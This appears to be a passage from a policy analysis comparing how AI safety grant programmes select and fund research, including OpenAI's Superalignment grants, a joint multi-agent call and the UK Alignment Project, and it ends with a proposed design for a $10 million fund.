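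Meridian Prime reported having a written policy on keeping documents, but it still lost access to its financial records. Such a policy is little use once the staff who follow it have left. After each stage of a round, the administrator should give somebody independent of the donors copies of the proposals, scores, reviewers' names, declared ties and decisions. Biosecurity proposals would need encryption and a short list of people allowed to open them. Public documents, such as the conflict-of-interest policy and the grant template, can go into a public web archive on the day the call opens.

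**A rule for rounds in progress.** What should happen depends on how far the review has got:

- If nobody has scored the proposals, the successor recruits outside reviewers and applies the published criteria.
- If reviewers have scored some of them, the same reviewers finish the job, so that one standard applies to everyone.
- If a ranking exists, the successor funds proposals in that order until the money runs out, and publishes a reason for every exception.

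In each case, applicants should hear within two weeks who is taking over and when to expect a decision, and they should be able to withdraw before the successor sees their proposals. The donors also need to set aside money to finish the review, because reviewers won't work for an administrator that can't pay them. At $150 an hour, 600 hours of reading would cost $90,000, less than 2% of what the second round awarded.

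## Outside administrator or company staff as reviewers

A company that picks its own grantees avoids the risk that an administrator might close while holding its money. OpenAI used both methods in 2024. Its nonprofit gave $1 million to the AISF and paid $4,927,000 in Superalignment grants, whose winners OpenAI had picked itself. OpenAI announced its own programme in December 2023, seven weeks after the AISF was announced. Both started with about $10 million and had Eric Schmidt as a backer.

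### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

OpenAI used "superalignment" to mean the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and as the name for its team working on it. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

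The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation, the question of whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a weaker supervisor. People would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman system. The list also included scalable oversight, honesty, evaluations and interpretability. None of the AISF's calls covered interpretability.

OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, a page of answers for applicants, describes the selection. After "our review of applications", OpenAI would tell the likely winners, check their details, give final approval and ask them to sign an agreement. So OpenAI both reviewed the applications and chose the winners. The page doesn't mention outside reviewers or a panel. The launch announcement credits 18 people, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, but not as reviewers, so it is unknown which of them read applications.

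OpenAI closed applications on 18 February 2024 and had promised a reply within four weeks, by 17 March. It aimed to pay the money within another month. The programme's pages don't show whether it met these dates or how many people applied.

The tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit lists 14 Superalignment grants to 13 recipients, all of them universities or academic institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The grants ranged from $102,000 to $950,000, with a median of $215,000, which is less than half the average grant in the AISF's second round. Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley received $950,000 each, together 39% of the total.

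The 14 grants account for only about half of the $10 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on LessWrong, estimates $9.9 million for the programme in 2024, compared with $3 million for the AISF. The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or foreign organisations, so if any of them won grants, someone else paid them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. If this is right, the programme was close to the reverse of the AISF, because a philanthropist paid for much of the research and a company's staff chose who did it.

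OpenAI still uses its own reviewers. OpenAI (2026) invited applications for research on teenagers' development, with a deadline of 6 October 2026, and said "a panel of internal experts and advisors" would review them. It promised to notify the winners by 13 November. It may give preference to studies involving ChatGPT and to projects whose evidence could inform regulation.

### The joint call on multi-agent safety

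In 2026 five funders issued a joint funding call on the risks that arise when many AI agents working for different people interact. The funders were Google DeepMind, Google's philanthropic arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes grants of up to $1 million for one to two years, in two tiers divided at $300,000.

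Three of the funders supplied starting points for the call's topics, which draw on a Google DeepMind paper, an ARIA programme document and a Cooperative AI Foundation report. The call names all three sources in its introduction, which is more open than the AISF's reading lists were.

Schmidt Sciences handles operations, but the funders consider applications together. The funder that pays for a project may add further conditions in the final award documents. The call has no information on whether the funders vote, whether any of them has a veto or whether Google DeepMind's researchers score proposals.

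This arrangement gives an awkward proposal more than one chance, since ARIA can still fund it if Google DeepMind doesn't like it. If three funders chose independently and each liked one proposal in ten, a proposal would have a 27% chance of pleasing at least one. Real funders have similar tastes, especially after reading the same applications together, so the true gain is smaller.

The drawback is that applicants don't know whose terms they will get. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for long projects in one-year gifts and decides whether to fund each later year after seeing progress. The call doesn't say whether Google does the same. If Google does, a grantee whose first-year results embarrassed the company would have to ask it for the second year's money.

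Two of the eight selection criteria, a reasonable budget and "philanthropic fit", would have improved the AISF's list. Philanthropic fit means that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway, and requiring it makes it harder for a company to use grants as cheap product development. The funders also barred for-profit firms from leading projects. Under that rule, Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights could not have won their AISF grants as lead applicants.

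Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders promised decisions in the autumn.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project uses company money, but a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, runs the selection. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first described their problem in up to 500 words, their deliverables in another 500 and their budget in 200. The institute assessed these outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team.

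Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to work on a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an adviser the institute assigned. A panel independent of the sponsors was to assess the results. This is a good design because applicants get expert help from people who don't judge the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

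However, the guidance also allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, were backing the project at that point. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, both were providing computing resources. The institute hasn't published whether either company scored applications, so its documents confirm outside review but don't rule out company review too.

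OpenAI's later gift of £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, is a clearer case. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, helps administer the grant. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review. It therefore joined after the institute had set the topics and experts had reviewed the proposals, when a donor has few ways left to shape the result. OpenAI could still have looked at the list of projects before deciding to give, and it didn't say whether it had.

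The institute has also published the names of the project's advisers, who guide its direction and research focus. They include Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, one of the 60 winners. The institute doesn't describe the advisers as choosing projects, so his role isn't evidence of favouritism, but a careful assessor would ask whether Bengio stood aside from anything involving LawZero.

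### The four programmes compared

| | AISF | Superalignment grants | Joint multi-agent call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the topics | Meridian issued them; drafters not published | OpenAI | The five funders | The institute, with named advisers |
| Who reviewed | Not published | OpenAI; names not published | The funders; names not published | Expert reviewers and a moderation board; funders could add their own scores |
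| Who decided | Meridian in the first round; who ranked the second not published | OpenAI | The funders; how they divide decisions not published | The institute; any role for funders not published |
| Time to decision | About ten months after the second-round deadlines | Four weeks promised; actual time not published | Autumn 2026, for an August deadline | Eight to ten weeks planned; actual time not published |
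| Cost of administration | Not published; roughly 4% at a guess | Overhead of about 2% of grants, without staff time | Not published | Not published |
| Technical knowledge | Reviewers' expertise not published | High, since OpenAI worked on the same topics | Probably high, since funders wrote the founding papers | High, with over 100 technical staff at the institute |
| Public record | Winners and project titles, without amounts | Recipients and amounts, without project titles | Criteria and detailed answers to questions | Winners, application numbers and advisers |

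The AISF described its projects but did not publish the exact sums, while OpenAI's return gives the exact sums but describes every project as "Superalignment Research Grant". An officer signed the return in November 2025, about 20 months after the date OpenAI had promised for its decisions. No programme in the table has published its reviewers' scores.

### Speed

The best practical argument for staff review is speed. A company's reviewers already know the subject and work in the same building, and the company doesn't have to negotiate a contract with an administrator first. OpenAI promised an answer in four weeks, while the AISF's applicants waited about ten months, partly because of Meridian's closure.

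But outside bodies can also be quick. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund had a median response time of 29 days in the period that Bergal (2023) covers, and by 2023 it was receiving about 90 applications a month. Half of the applicants waited longer than the median, so this isn't quite the same as OpenAI's promise. The fund's grants were much smaller, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety work, and small grants need less checking.

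The length of applications and the number of review stages probably affect speed more than who employs the reviewers. In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI told researchers to keep their main application short. For an earlier programme of seed grants, the UK AI Security Institute received over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut them to 82, and an expert panel then chose 20. That sort of review is slow because it needs work from so many people.

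The Alignment Project planned to be much faster. The institute meant to send first-stage results a week after the deadline. It received more than 800 outlines of up to 1,200 words each, so reviewers might have had close to a million words to read in that week. It planned to notify everyone by 19 November 2025 and published the winners in 2026. Both outside bodies and companies can promise speed and then get more applications than they expected.

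### Knowledge of the models

Company staff know which experiments have already failed and which methods look promising. They can also help grantees after the award. OpenAI, for example, planned to invite its grantees to a shared chat group with its researchers and to hold office hours. This support might be worth almost as much as the money to a graduate student new to alignment.

The weakness of using company staff as reviewers is that people tend to know their own agenda best. In *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Burns, Leike and colleagues announced OpenAI's research in this area together with the grant programme, and wrote that they were especially keen to fund work on the same subject. Four of the eight authors are also among the 18 people credited on the grants announcement. A researcher who thought the approach was a dead end might reasonably have expected an unenthusiastic response.

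Outside reviewers also favour certain subjects. Open Philanthropy admitted that the research areas in its technical safety call lean towards those its grant evaluators know. But a company benefits directly when other people extend its methods, particularly when it has released the code, as OpenAI had. Everyone else benefits too if grantees publish, as OpenAI expected them to.

An outside body can gain much of the same knowledge by hiring former company staff. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits will know less about unreleased models as time passes, but they no longer work for the companies whose models the grantees study. Few administrators can afford to hire such people. FAR.AI, the research organisation that later won an AISF grant, had $12 million from Open Philanthropy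 to give away. According to its *Grantmaking*, it could consider only researchers whom experts had nominated, because it didn't have the capacity to evaluate more. So giving the money to an outside body doesn't guarantee an open competition.

### Useful and friendly work

Staff may prefer projects that help their employer, or researchers who are easy to get on with. The public record can't show whether this happened with the Superalignment grants, because the return lists only institutions.

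Carnegie Mellon received one of the two largest grants, and Kolter, who heads its machine learning department, joined the OpenAI board in August 2024. That was about five months after the date OpenAI had promised for its decisions, so any influence is unlikely. But an outsider can't tell whether the money went to Kolter's department, which a published project title would probably show.

How much this risk matters depends on the subject. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation is unlikely to embarrass OpenAI, which will want to know if the method fails. The AISF funded tests of how dangerous released models are, and a bad result could hurt sales or bring in a regulator. Whether or not OpenAI planned this, it used its own staff as reviewers where its conflict of interest was milder and an outside administrator where it was stronger.

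The 2026 grants on teenagers don't fit that pattern. OpenAI's internal panel is choosing who will study young people and may prefer research on ChatGPT, and the results may reach regulators. The panel may well choose good researchers, but a finding against the company would matter on this subject, and readers will discount favourable findings because OpenAI picked the researchers. Favourable results would be more useful to OpenAI if someone else had chosen the projects.

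OpenAI's reasons for funding the Alignment Project are also a good argument for outside reviewers. It wrote that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research, and it wanted independent teams to explore ideas that might not fit any one organisation's roadmap. If that's the aim, employees who work on a company's roadmap are the wrong people to choose which ideas to fund.

### Cost

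In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit spent $164,975 on everything except grants, about 2% of the $7.6 million it gave away. Accounting was the largest item, and the tax return lists no payments to reviewers. The nonprofit paid its only employee, treasurer Chris Clark, $12,933, and a related OpenAI organisation paid the rest of Clark's salary. Clark is also one of the 18 people credited on the grants announcement. The company's payroll evidently covered the cost of reading the applications, so the 2% leaves out what was probably the largest expense besides the grants.

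Staff review can be expensive, and it looks cheap mainly because nobody bills the company for it. An engineer whose pay and benefits come to $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour. At that rate, 600 hours of reading, enough for a round the size of the AISF's second, would cost $300,000, compared with the $90,000 that outside reviewers might charge. The company also loses those hours of its engineers' research time.

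An outside administrator has costs that a company doesn't, such as its own accounts, lawyers and bank fees. Many of these costs are about the same for a small fund as for a large one. If they came to $300,000, they would use up 3% of a $10 million fund and 30% of a $1 million fund.

### Collapse

Meridian's closure is an argument against using an outside administrator, but company programmes can collapse too. In May 2024, about two months after the Superalignment decisions were due, Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, as Prometheus Root's *Jan Leike* recounts. Leike went to Anthropic. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowships after the first year if they went well, but its pages on the programme don't announce a second year.

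Meridian closed before the second round's money had gone out, whereas OpenAI's promised payment dates had passed by the time it dissolved its team. A university that already had its gift could carry on. Grantees on yearly instalments were in a weaker position, because OpenAI had planned to review their progress before each payment. Paying early protects researchers if an outside administrator closes or a company dissolves its team, but the funder gives up some control over how they spend the money.

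Government programmes are steadier, but they are not permanent. When the institute announced its 60 winners, it planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. It now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Choosing a form for $10 million

Suppose three AI companies want to spend $10 million on outside tests of their models' safeguards. Company staff would be poor reviewers because the most valuable proposals would be those most likely to show that a reviewer's employer had failed. Each company's staff would also be reading about weaknesses in its rivals' products. If the companies issued a joint call for proposals but each picked its own projects, the easiest way for a company to fund a harsh test would be to aim it at a competitor.

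An outside administrator is the best fit here, provided it has other income and would survive without this fund. A public research funder or an established foundation meets that condition more often than a consultancy living from project to project. A workable budget might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 20 grants averaging $450,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Running the fund for two years | $400,000 |
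| Paying reviewers | $100,000 |
| Reserve for finishing the round under a successor | $500,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 |

The review would have two stages. If 300 researchers sent two-page outlines and two people each spent 20 minutes on every outline, the first stage would take 200 hours. The administrator would then invite 40 full proposals, and three reviewers would each spend two hours on every proposal, which would take another 240 hours. At $150 an hour, the whole review would cost $66,000, leaving a third of the budget line for late reviewers and a final meeting. Half of the people who wrote full proposals would win a grant. Everyone would have an answer within 14 weeks, with four weeks for the outlines, four for writing full proposals and six for the final review.

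Other conditions favour other forms:

- One company wants newcomers to work on a method its own staff invented, and a negative result wouldn't embarrass it. Staff review is fine, particularly for small grants, and the company should publish project titles and amounts. Two or three outside readers could look at the borderline cases.
- An existing programme has more good proposals than money. The donors should add to it after the ranking is finished, as OpenAI did. The Alignment Project's 60 grants averaged about £450,000, so $10 million would have paid for roughly 16 of the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out.
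- The donors want different things, or the law restricts them in different ways. A joint call suits them, but they should publish each funder's extra conditions before the deadline and name the funder of every project.
- The fund is closer to $1 million than to $10 million. Setting up an administrator would eat too much of it, so the donors should use an existing programme, or one company should keep the money and commit in writing to follow an outside panel's ranking.
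- The research needs models that the companies haven't released. Company staff then have to be involved in the testing, whoever picks the projects, and the donors should settle access before the call opens.

If the three companies couldn't find an administrator with money of its own, the outside panel would be the next best choice at $10 million too. The companies would have to publish the panel's members and ranking, because without legal separation only the embarrassment of publicly departing from the ranking would hold them to it.
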